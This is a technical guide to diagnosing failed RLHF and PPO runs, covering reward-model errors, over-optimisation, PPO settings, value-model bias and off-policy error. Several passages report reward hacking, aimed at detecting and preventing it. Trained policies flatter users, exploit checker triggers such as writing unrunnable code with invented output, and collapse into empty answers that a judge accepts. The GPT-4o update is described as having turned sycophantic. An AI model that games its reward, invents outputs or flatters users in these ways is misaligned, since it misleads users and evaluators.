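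An automatic judge can replace some of the human raters if it wasn't used to label the reward model's training data. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, cites a finding that nine leading language models used as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, because they made the same mistakes. A hundred human labels on pairs the judge has also labelled would show whether it is reliable enough for the task.

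The new comparisons can also help repair the reward model. In Razin and colleagues' table, switching the training data entirely to the starting policy's responses raised accuracy on such responses from 58.7% to 66.0%. The team should hold back some of the new pairs to test the repaired model.

### Paired edits

Relabelling can show where the reward model disagrees with the labels without showing why, because two unedited responses of different length usually differ in content as well. A paired edit changes one property of a response and keeps the substance the same. For example, an engineer can restate a point without adding information, turn paragraphs into bullet points, or put a compliment to the user before the answer. The reward model then scores both the original and the edited version.

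Even a small average bonus can matter, because the policy can earn it on every prompt. The formula for the best possible policy in the known-answer test also applies here. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers open with a compliment, which adds $\Delta$ points without affecting the rest of the score. The best policy multiplies the odds of a compliment by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, a bonus of only 0.23 points puts compliments in half of all answers, and a bonus of 0.6 points puts them in more than 99.9%. A real run may stop well short of the best policy, but it will still shift toward more compliments.

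Edits need controls because a language model that inserts a compliment may also smooth the wording. The test should include neutral rewrites and the reverse edit, which removes compliments from answers that have them. People should also compare a sample of the pairs, since some readers find bullet points clearer.

Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with GRPO against a model that scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. An RLHF team can test a whole run the same way, by rephrasing responses from an early and a late checkpoint and comparing how far the scores drop for each.

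*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measured how often such edits reverse a ranking. It tested four reward models on 2,312 response pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, editing only the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote the words that most affected the scores, for up to 15 rounds. This reversed 31% to 53% of the rankings, depending on the reward model. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one, such as a statement that it was helpful and safe. This reversed 27% to 76% of the rankings.

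These results come from a deliberate search for failures, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording changes a ranking. A person might also take an added warning seriously. Still, rewriting reversed 41% of the correct rankings from one of the reward models, a Skywork model that leads the table of top models in Malik and colleagues' paper.

The study also looked for the cause inside the reward models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For the Skywork model, a classifier using these features distinguished rewritten pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% using the raw activity. A correction learned from the features restored 81.3% of the rankings that added phrases had reversed, but only 20.5% of those reversed by rewriting. The study did not include an RLHF run,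 so it is unclear whether PPO would find the same weaknesses.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection tests a reward model without PPO. For each prompt, the reference model writes $n$ responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. People or an independent judge then compare it with a response picked at random from the same set. With 300 prompts and $n = 16$, a win rate of 40% for the selected responses would be about 3.5 standard errors below the 50% expected by chance. Selecting by reward would then give worse responses than selecting at random, and PPO could not be the cause because the test does not use it.

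The selection also has a known KL from the reference model. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. Picking the best of $n$ makes that response $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely, so the KL is the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log u$ over the selected responses. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is exact if scores never tie and an upper bound if they do. At $n = 16$ it is about 1.8 nats.

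A reward model that passes a best-of-16 test, at a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats, can still fail in PPO. Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models, for example, did well in best-of-16 selection but badly in PPO. Best-of-16 selection makes a response at most 16 times as likely as before. If the reward model overrates a pattern found in one of 10,000 responses, only about 0.16% of the sets of 16 will contain it, so the test will almost certainly miss it. PPO can make the same pattern appear in nearly every response at a KL divergence of about 9 nats. Best-of-n selection would need about 10²² samples per prompt to reach the 50 nats of one of Huang and colleagues' failed runs.

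Repeating the test on samples from a later PPO checkpoint partly overcomes this limit. If selecting by reward improves the reference model's answers but worsens those of the checkpoint at a KL divergence of 25 nats, the reward model stopped tracking answer quality somewhere between the two.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller ones and used the large one to measure true quality. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in quality:

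$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning with PPO. Each has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
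| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL at which the gain is back to zero | 4 times the KL at the peak | About 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ in the reinforcement-learning formula, quality peaks at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. By 148 nats, the gain has fallen to zero. The formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

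A low peak suggests a bad reward model rather than a low KL coefficient. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave higher peaks. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the true quality reached at a given KL, so it worked much like stopping early, though they cautioned that the KL penalty result might depend on their settings.

Estimating a peak in advance is risky because a small error in the measured gain can move the estimate a long way. For reinforcement learning, a plot of $R/d$ against $\log d$ should be a straight line with slope $-\beta$. If a team measures a gain of 1.0 at 4 nats and 1.2 at 16 nats, the formula puts the peak at 17 nats. If the second gain were really 1.4, the peak would be at 55 nats. A few checkpoints can show that quality has started to fall, but rarely how far the next run can safely go.

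Work since 2025 has shown limits to these curves. They relate quality to distance, not time, and Razin and colleagues' results show that a reward model with a lower eventual peak can be ahead early on, so a short trial can favour the wrong one. Malik and colleagues' mismatches suggest that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are specific to each pairing of reward model and policy, so a team can't reuse them with a new policy. Some reward errors don't produce a smooth rise and fall in quality.

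### Errors that the policy can learn to use

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in a verifiable reward. It trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums with several decimal numbers, using an algorithm related to GRPO. After training with an error-free answer checker, the smaller model solved 85.6% of new problems at the first attempt. When the checker accepted a random half of the wrong answers during training, the model still reached 82.2%.

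Systematic errors did far more damage. Accuracy ended at 64.3% when the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and at 0.6% when the word was "python". With "python", the model had learned to write code that it couldn't run and invent the output, rather than just add the word to its usual working. The same error didn't affect an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" to begin with.

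To explain the difference, the researchers measured whether responses containing a trigger tended to be correct before training. The conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is their advantage under the correct checker. They then trained dozens of models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern. With a correct checker, the success rate would have been about 0.9.

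| Phrase that earned a reward | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers led to collapse. A phrase associated with correct answers stalled progress, because the policy earned full reward whether or not it solved the problem. A rarer phrase associated with wrong answers disappeared before the policy could exploit it.

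The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the training results. In one test, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. In another, it accepted close answers only if they were also on one side of the correct one. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but gave worse results, apparently because it taught the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

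These experiments used a reward of 0 or 1, so a single trigger could earn as much as a correct answer. A learned reward model usually adds a bonus that competes with real differences in quality, so the damage may be more gradual. The same measurement still works well for a learned reward model. If 12% of the reference model's answers end with a summary, and the reward model ranks them above other answers to the same prompt while people rank them below, training can easily reinforce the error and will make the policy worse. Such a trait deserves attention before one that is rare or harmless.

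A reward model's errors can also grow as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In another study they cover, five of ten runs rewarded by a language-model judge collapsed on maths problems. They mostly collapsed into empty responses that the judge accepted, and it would have been easy to find this flaw in the judge before training.

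*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes verifier fuzzing, a systematic search for bugs in a checker. A program generates many flawed answers, runs them through the checker and a stricter version of it, and records where the two disagree. Checkers with planted bugs accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, averaged over ten seeds, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray chose the bugs, so these rates don't estimate how often real checkers fail, and he didn't train a language model in these tests.

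The trials on existing software are more informative. A public maths checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's stricter rules rejected, all of them partial answers. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't read any of them, so the result doesn't show that it can detect wrong calls.

The same approach works for a learned reward model. An engineer can score empty responses, copies of the prompt, answers to a different question, text cut off halfway and one good sentence repeated fifty times. Each should score well below an ordinary answer. The engineer should also check that the reward model received the whole text, because a program that silently shortens long inputs may cut off the flawed part.

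### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

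The usual checks had not stopped the release. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a rerun without the new signal, so the thumbs ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

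Testing each reward separately could have missed this kind of fault, because the harm may depend on how the signals are weighted. Suppose the main reward subtracts 0.4 points for a flattering answer and the user-feedback reward adds 0.6. Flattery then lowers the total by 0.1 points if the user-feedback reward has half weight, but raises it by 0.2 at full weight. A team that combines rewards should therefore run its paired edits on the total that the policy is trained to maximise, and repeat them whenever a weight changes.

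## Testing the PPO settings and the value model

If a run fails even though the reward model agrees with people on the policy's own responses, the next things to check are PPO's settings and the value model. Short reruns can test most of them. The engineer restores a full checkpoint from before the trouble, changes one setting and trains past the point where the original run failed. A second rerun with no change shows whether the failure recurs.

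The learning rate, the number of updates per batch and the clip range control how much the policy changes on each batch. The KL coefficient controls how far the policy can move from the reference model, and the remaining settings affect the quality of the training signal.

| Setting | Signs that it is too low | Signs that it is too high | Short rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Score and KL barely move, although gradients look normal | Clip fraction and KL from the sampling policy climb, then the score crashes | A third of the rate for three times as many updates |
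| Updates per batch | Stable but slow progress for the number of responses sampled | Clip fraction rises steeply from pass to pass | One update per batch, compared after equal numbers of updates |
| Clip range | Later passes change almost nothing, and entropy may fall | Later passes move the policy as if there were no clip | One update per batch, which switches clipping off |
| KL coefficient | KL from the reference model keeps rising while quality falls | Score and KL stay flat | Half and double the coefficient, compared at equal KL |
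| Batch size | Curves jump from batch to batch and differ between seeds | Slow progress, or stale rollouts by the end of each batch | Another size with the same number of updates per batch |
| $\lambda$ | Value-model errors steer the updates | Advantages are noisy | $\lambda = 1$ with a larger batch |

### Step size

PPO code usually trains with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running measure of its size. Multiplying the whole loss by ten therefore barely changes the size of the step, which depends mostly on the learning rate. The distance the policy can move on one batch grows with the learning rate times the number of updates. A batch of 512 responses, split into minibatches of 64 and used four times, gives 32 updates.

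A rerun at a lower learning rate needs proportionally more updates before anyone can call the problem fixed. When Song and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth, the run still crashed, only later, and the learning rate times the number of updates at the crash was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ both times. Their run that never crashed reached 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is much better evidence of stability.

Running only one update per batch tests whether reusing rollouts contributes to the crash. If the run survives as many updates as the original needed to fail, reuse was probably part of the problem, and fewer passes over each batch or a lower learning rate should help. If it still crashes, the clip range can't be responsible, because clipping has no effect on the first update on each batch. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the clip range did little to prevent collapse, so it is rarely the best setting to try first.

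The highest safe learning rate also depends on how noisy the advantages are. Chen and colleagues raised their learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and tracked the first 500 updates. KL stayed fairly low under standard RLHF. But at 10⁻⁵, rewards fell below zero for two methods that give each token its own share of the reward, and stayed there for much of the run while KL kept rising. For one of these methods, KL began to spike around step 450. This was a single illustrative run, but a team that changes how it assigns credit should test its learning rate again.

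### The KL coefficient

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusually thorough search over PPO settings, mainly on a 3-billion-parameter model, using a learned reward model. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a lower KL coefficient gave a higher final reward. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before it reached its highest reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. The pattern held across more than 20 runs. In a typical collapse, the policy suddenly began refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences, the average response became shorter, and the reward dropped.

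Lowering the coefficient can't reduce the best reward a policy could achieve, so these collapses were optimisation failures. The threshold is mostly of historical interest because it depends on the reward model's scale and the training library of the time.

A rough calculation gives a more portable starting point. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy that maximises the penalised reward then has a KL of

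$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a coefficient of 0.1 puts this policy at 12.5 nats and a coefficient of 0.05 puts it at 50, which shows why halving the coefficient can have such a large effect. A team aiming for 10 nats would choose a coefficient of about 0.11. This is only a first guess, because real scores don't stay normal so far into the tail and a run may stop long before the optimum.

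Reruns with half and double the KL coefficient should be compared at equal KL, since the policy moves faster with the smaller coefficient. If answers are equally good at 10 nats in both runs, the coefficient only determines how far the policy moves, and the reward model limits how far it can usefully go. If answers are already worse at 10 nats in the run with the smaller coefficient, its updates are probably damaging the policy, and a lower learning rate is worth trying. When score and KL are both flat, removing the KL penalty for 50 batches shows whether it was holding the policy back.

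Raising the coefficient may not be the best fix if the main problem is lost knowledge. Lin and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that the larger ones only partly prevented the model from forgetting skills such as translation. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF preserved more of those skills at the same reward.

### Batch size and normalisation

Lin and colleagues found training unstable with batches of 128 and 2,048 responses and settled on 512. Noise could explain the instability at 128, where the average score has a standard error of 0.09 standard deviations, twice that at 512. At 2,048 the standard error is only 0.02, so noise can't be the cause. If the minibatch size stayed the same, the larger batch also meant four times as many updates as a batch of 512 before the policy generated new responses. A fair test of batch size therefore keeps the number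 of updates per batch fixed by enlarging the minibatches in proportion.

Normalisation can cause a slower failure. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, first normalised the reward model's scores with a moving average and standard deviation, and training often diverged suddenly. Normalising the advantages within each batch worked much better and kept the gradient norm roughly constant. But the norm stayed constant even after the scores had stopped improving and the gradient's direction had become chaotic, and the policy then gradually deteriorated.

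For example, responses might differ in quality by 1 point early in a run and by 0.1 points near the end, with 0.1 points of noise in the scores throughout. After normalisation, the late updates are as large as the early ones but contain as much noise as signal. Kutalev and Markoff recommend stopping early or lowering the learning rate once the score has risen substantially.

Over-optimisation also makes responses worse late in a run, but the reward model's score usually keeps rising. Repeating the late phase with a batch four times as large halves the noise, which helps to distinguish noise from over-optimisation. The decline should slow if noise was the cause and continue if the reward model is giving bad responses high scores.

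### A value model that starts out wrong

The usual practice of starting the value model from the reward model's weights can fail on long responses. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* while training a model to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with rewards from a program that checked the final answer. As soon as training started, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward did not favor short responses, so the researchers looked at the advantages and found that they were higher for earlier tokens.

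This bias arises because the reward model was trained to score text only at the end-of-text token. It tends to give unfinished responses lower scores the earlier they break off, so a value model with the same weights predicts a higher reward with each new token, even if the response isn't getting better. Each rise counts as a small positive error, and GAE adds these errors up.

If the value model's prediction rises by 0.01 per token and $\lambda$ is 0.95, a token 200 places from the end gets a spurious advantage of 0.2, while a token 5 places from the end gets about 0.05. Whitening subtracts the mean advantage, which leaves the late tokens with negative advantages, so training makes long continuations less likely.

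Huang and colleagues used the same starting weights without this collapse, but their summaries had at most 53 tokens. The bias should matter more in RLHF runs with long chat responses. An engineer can measure the bias before training. For each position, such as token 100, the engineer takes all responses that reach it and compares the value model's average prediction there with the average final reward of the same responses. On the first batch there is no KL penalty, so the two averages should match at every position. Predictions that start too low and climb towards the final reward show the bias.

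Yuan and colleagues kept responses from shrinking by training the value model before PPO. They sampled responses from a fixed policy, trained the value model on the rewards those responses received, and stopped once value loss and explained variance had stabilized. They reused the saved value model in all later runs. A short RLHF test is to freeze the policy for the first 20 to 50 batches while the value model learns. If responses no longer shrink when policy training begins, the value model's starting weights probably caused the problem.

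### How the final reward gets lost

Long responses also weaken the reward's effect on early tokens, even when the value model starts well. To compute a token's advantage, GAE multiplies the prediction error $k$ tokens later by $\lambda^k$ (with $\gamma = 1$). The reward enters through the error at the last token, so when $\lambda < 1$ it contributes less to the advantages of earlier tokens.

| $\lambda$ | Weight 20 tokens back | 100 tokens back | 500 tokens back |
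|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the common default GAE λ of 0.95, the final reward has essentially no direct effect on the update for the first token of a 500-token response. That update depends on whether the value model predicts a higher reward after a promising start. But the value model's own targets use the same formula, so its early predictions are also trained mostly on its predictions a few dozen tokens later. The final reward's influence therefore has to move back through the response in many small steps, unless the value model generalises from late positions to early ones.

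In RLHF this can distort the balance between the score and the KL penalty. PPO applies the penalty at every token, but the score comes only at the end of the response. For an early token, nearby penalties therefore count at nearly full weight while the score counts for very little. With a poor value model, the start of each response may stay close to the reference model while the ending changes a lot. Plotting KL by token position would show this.

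Yuan and colleagues propose training the value model with $\lambda = 1$, so that its target is the reward the response actually received, while keeping $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages to limit noise. They argue that using a separately trained value model adds no bias to the policy's updates, but this holds only for the prediction subtracted at the current token. With $\lambda$ below 1, the advantage also contains predictions for later tokens, and errors in those can still bias the updates. The separate setting helps because it makes the predictions more accurate.

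The two changes together raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, and both were essential in the researchers' ablations. They were tested on very long mathematical responses with a verifiable reward, so the gain should be much smaller for a chat model with 200-token answers. The decay still occurs in any run that gives its reward at the end of the response, because it depends only on $\lambda$ and the response length.

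### A value model that lags behind

The value model learns from responses the policy has already written, so its predictions fall behind if the policy changes quickly. Lin and colleagues saw the value loss rise sharply before or during each collapse they examined, which made them suspect the value model. They tried a higher learning rate for it, a lower one, and rates that rose or fell every ten batches, but none of these helped much.

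After a collapse, they then tried restarting from the policy of three iterations earlier with a fresh value model, training only the value model for one iteration. Training still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations, but it reached a much higher reward first.

The result fits the idea that a damaged value model was driving the collapse, but doesn't prove it. The restart also returned the policy to a healthier state and gave it new responses to learn from. Returning to the earlier checkpoint may have been enough on its own. The idea of restarting came from the pretraining of Google's PaLM language model, where engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint when the loss spiked, and pretraining has no value model. Testing whether the value model mattered would require a restart from the same checkpoint with the old value model.

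The second collapse also means that the restart didn't remove the underlying cause. Lag in the value model seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a faster-learning value model should then have helped. A rising value loss could equally be a result of the collapse, since rewards are hard to predict when the policy suddenly changes its behaviour. The improvement was in the reward model's score, which is weak evidence that the answers were better.

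Two short tests give clearer evidence. In the first, the engineer freezes the policy shortly before the collapse and trains only the value model for ten batches. If explained variance recovers and the collapse doesn't follow when training resumes, the value model's lag behind the policy probably contributed. If explained variance stays low even with the policy frozen, the rewards may be too noisy to predict, or the targets may contain a bug.

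The second test sets $\lambda = 1$ for the policy as well. An inaccurate value model then makes the advantages noisier but can't bias them towards the wrong tokens, and a larger batch compensates for the noise. If the collapse disappears, value-model errors were probably biasing the updates. If it still happens at the same point, the learning rate, the rewards or the stored probabilities are more likely causes.

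### Entropy collapse and the upper clip limit

A standard clip range can narrow the policy's choices too quickly. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system for verifiable rewards, reports that entropy fell rapidly with both plain PPO and plain GRPO, and traces the problem to the upper clip limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops receiving a gradient once its probability passes 0.012. The limit never restrains a token with a probability of 0.9, because its probability would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible.

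If a token's probability could rise by at most 20% per batch, it would take 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5. With a 30% limit, it would take 15. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit. It keeps the lower limit unchanged because widening it would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, and a token the policy never samples can't earn a reward.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that a higher upper limit helps to preserve entropy. Experiments in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suggest that entropy falls because of the tokens that training makes more likely. Entropy fell most when the policy learned only from tokens with advantages of zero or above, and stayed high when it learned only from those with advantages of zero or below. A run with the raised limit ended with an entropy of 0.54, and a variant called Clip-Lower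 ended at 0.016. Their scores were almost equal on one test average (43.96 and 43.90) and about 6 points apart on another, so low entropy alone is a poor reason to reject a model.

Raising the limit alone isn't always enough, as Verma concluded after seeing a search agent's entropy collapse at step 30. His next version used Clip-Cov, which *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2025) describes as holding back updates on a small random set of tokens with high covariance. For these tokens, high probability tends to go with high advantage, so reinforcing them narrows the distribution fastest.

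*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) links entropy collapse to groups in which every response earns the same reward. These groups waste computation, but they provide no policy gradient, so they can't lower entropy themselves.

This evidence comes from reasoning tasks, where trying unusual approaches can help. An RLHF policy may become more predictable because people prefer a consistent style. The clipping argument still applies to RLHF if the run makes several updates per batch. To test it, an engineer can start three runs from a checkpoint saved before entropy fell, one with the original settings, one with an upper clipping limit of 1.3, and one with a single update per batch. If entropy falls just as fast in all three after the same number of updates, clipping isn't the cause, and the learning rate or the reward model needs checking.

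### Loss averaging and response length

Many training programs divide each response's loss by its number of tokens, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this choice may have contributed to the steady growth in response length in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero. Several popular open-source PPO programs use the same division, so the bias isn't limited to GRPO.

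The table gives the weight of each token in a batch of two bad responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of −1.

| How the program averages | Each token of the short response | Each token of the long response |
|---|---|---|
| Within each response, then over responses | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Over all tokens in the batch | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| By a constant, here 2 responses × 1,000 tokens | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

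In the first row, training lowers the probability of each token in the long response only a tenth as strongly. A policy can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a bad response by making it longer. Among good responses, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the expected pattern in experiments, where a method trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses.

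*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends dividing the summed token loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length. Averaging over all tokens gives the same relative weights within a batch, although the overall weight changes with the batch's total length. This makes Verma's claim that averaging over all tokens causes responses to grow longer less convincing. When responses grow longer in a run that uses this average, a reward that favours long answers is at least as likely a cause.

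The correction may affect length more than quality. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on good and bad samples under both the standard and the corrected loss, and found the same performance trends.

The averaging bias and a reward model that scores long answers higher look the same on a plot of average length, but their effects on the saved rollouts differ. Although Lambert lists length bias among the known challenges of RLHF, the reward model is not always responsible for it.

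| Cause | Trace in the rollouts | Short test |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model favours length | Longer responses to the same prompt score higher, even when people prefer the shorter one | Compare its accuracy on pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is |
| The loss averages within each response | Responses with negative advantages grow longer, while those with positive advantages don't | Divide by a constant and rerun from the same checkpoint |
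| The value model starts with a position bias | Responses shrink from the first batches, and early tokens have higher advantages | Train the value model before the policy |

Kutalev and Markoff used the accuracy test on their own reward model. For summaries written by their starting policy, it agreed with people on 72% of pairs in which people preferred the longer summary, but on only 34% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one, which is worse than chance. The reward model had learned from other models' responses, and on held-out pairs of those responses the figures were 78% and 59%, so the usual validation data understated the problem.

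Both causes can be present in one run. If dividing by a constant halves the growth in length, the reward model may well explain the rest. The rerun should keep the same reward model and prompts. The engineer should compare the quality of answers of similar length, because a shorter answer can score lower just because it is shorter.

### Starting values

Chen and colleagues give a complete set of PPO settings from 2026 for a run with a learned reward model. The table compares them with the older settings of Lin and colleagues.

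| Setting | 2026 recipe | 2023 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters, trained with LoRA | OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters, all weights trained |
| Reward | Learned model, 2 billion parameters | Learned model |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 16, in minibatches of 2 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 2 | 2 |
| Clip range | 0.1 | Not specified |
| KL coefficient | 0.15 | 0.05 |
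| $\lambda$ | 0.95 | Not specified |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.005 | Not specified |

LoRA trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Lin and colleagues suggest it can reach a higher reward than full training because it is less prone to collapse, so the 2026 learning rate may be too high for a run that trains every weight. The batch of 16 suits a single processor but makes each batch's average score very noisy. Two passes over each batch in minibatches of 2 give 16 updates, which may be one reason for the narrow clip range.

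The 2026 recipe samples with top-p at 0.9, which can make the KL estimate negative, so a new run should start by sampling from the full distribution. Chen and colleagues also describe a test with a KL constraint of 0.1 as stricter than their default. If that number is the KL coefficient, it is a weaker penalty than the default of 0.15, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of a stronger one.

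The 2026 recipe has a high KL coefficient and a low value-loss weight compared with Lambert's typical ranges. Runs with stale rollouts may need a much lower learning rate, as Song and colleagues' small models with verifiable rewards did. A team starting a new RLHF run could begin with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, two passes per batch and $\lambda = 0.95$, then choose the KL coefficient based on the spread of its own reward model's scores. If responses run to several hundred tokens, it makes sense to train the value model with $\lambda = 1$ from the start.

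## Testing the policy update

Even with an accurate reward model and sensible settings, a run can fail because the trainer applies a different update from the one the algorithm prescribes. The importance ratios are the best place to start. Nearly all the experiments below used verifiable rewards, but they test sampling and updating code that RLHF runs also use.

### What PPO's clip leaves unbounded

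PPO's clip sets no upper limit on the ratio of a token with a negative advantage. For example, if the clip range is 0.2 and a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.02, its ratio is 20. With an advantage of +1, PPO caps the token's term in the objective at 1.2 and the token contributes no gradient, but with an advantage of −1, PPO keeps the unclipped term of −20 and the token's gradient gets 20 times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

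A strong push against a bad token is reasonable if the policy really has made it 20 times as likely, but does damage if that ratio is wrong. The gradients of ordinary tokens partly cancel when they point in unrelated directions, so if they are equally long, about 400 of them would have to be added together to match the length of this one token's gradient.

Dual clipping adds a second limit, $c$, for tokens with negative advantages:

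$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_t\big),\; c\,\hat{A}_t\Big)$$

The training library veRL uses $c = 3$, as does *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026). The term of −20 then becomes −3, a constant, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

| Ratio | Advantage | PPO's term | Gradient weight in PPO | Gradient weight with dual clipping |
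|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −1 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The drawback of dual clipping is that a bad token whose probability really has risen twentyfold gets no correction from that batch. To see whether dual clipping matters, an engineer can add up the gradient weights in a saved batch and find the share that comes from negative-advantage tokens with ratios above 3. If that share jumps whenever the gradient norm does, it is worth rerunning with dual clipping, though the rerun won't show where the large ratios came from.

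### Three sources of off-policy error

Training is off-policy when the policy that generated the responses differs from the one the trainer is updating. Repeated updates on one batch, staleness or training-inference mismatch can cause this difference.

Li and colleagues separate the mismatch from the effect of changed weights by running the trainer once more with the sampler's weights. A fourth probability, from the trainer just before its first update on the batch, separates staleness from repeated updates as well. For one token, the four values might be:

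| Where the probability comes from | Probability | Ratio to the row above | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 0.20 | | |
| Trainer with the sampler's weights | 0.21 | 1.05 | Training-inference mismatch |
| Trainer before its first update on the batch | 0.25 | 1.19 | Staleness |
| Trainer now | 0.30 | 1.20 | Repeated updates |

The three ratios multiply to 1.5, but the ratio PPO clips depends on which probability the code puts in the denominator. With the trainer's probability from just before the batch, the ratio is 1.2, which leaves out staleness and mismatch. With the probability the trainer computes using the sampler's weights, it is 1.43, which includes staleness but not mismatch. With the sampler's own probability, it is 1.5, which includes both.

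Li and colleagues show how much the source of the error matters. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps with two deliberately poor samplers, one running in 8-bit precision and the other keeping its starting weights throughout. The model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training with an accurate, up-to-date sampler.

| Correction | Accuracy with the 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with the stale sampler |
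|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO, with the ratio taken from just before each batch | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated weights and score centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

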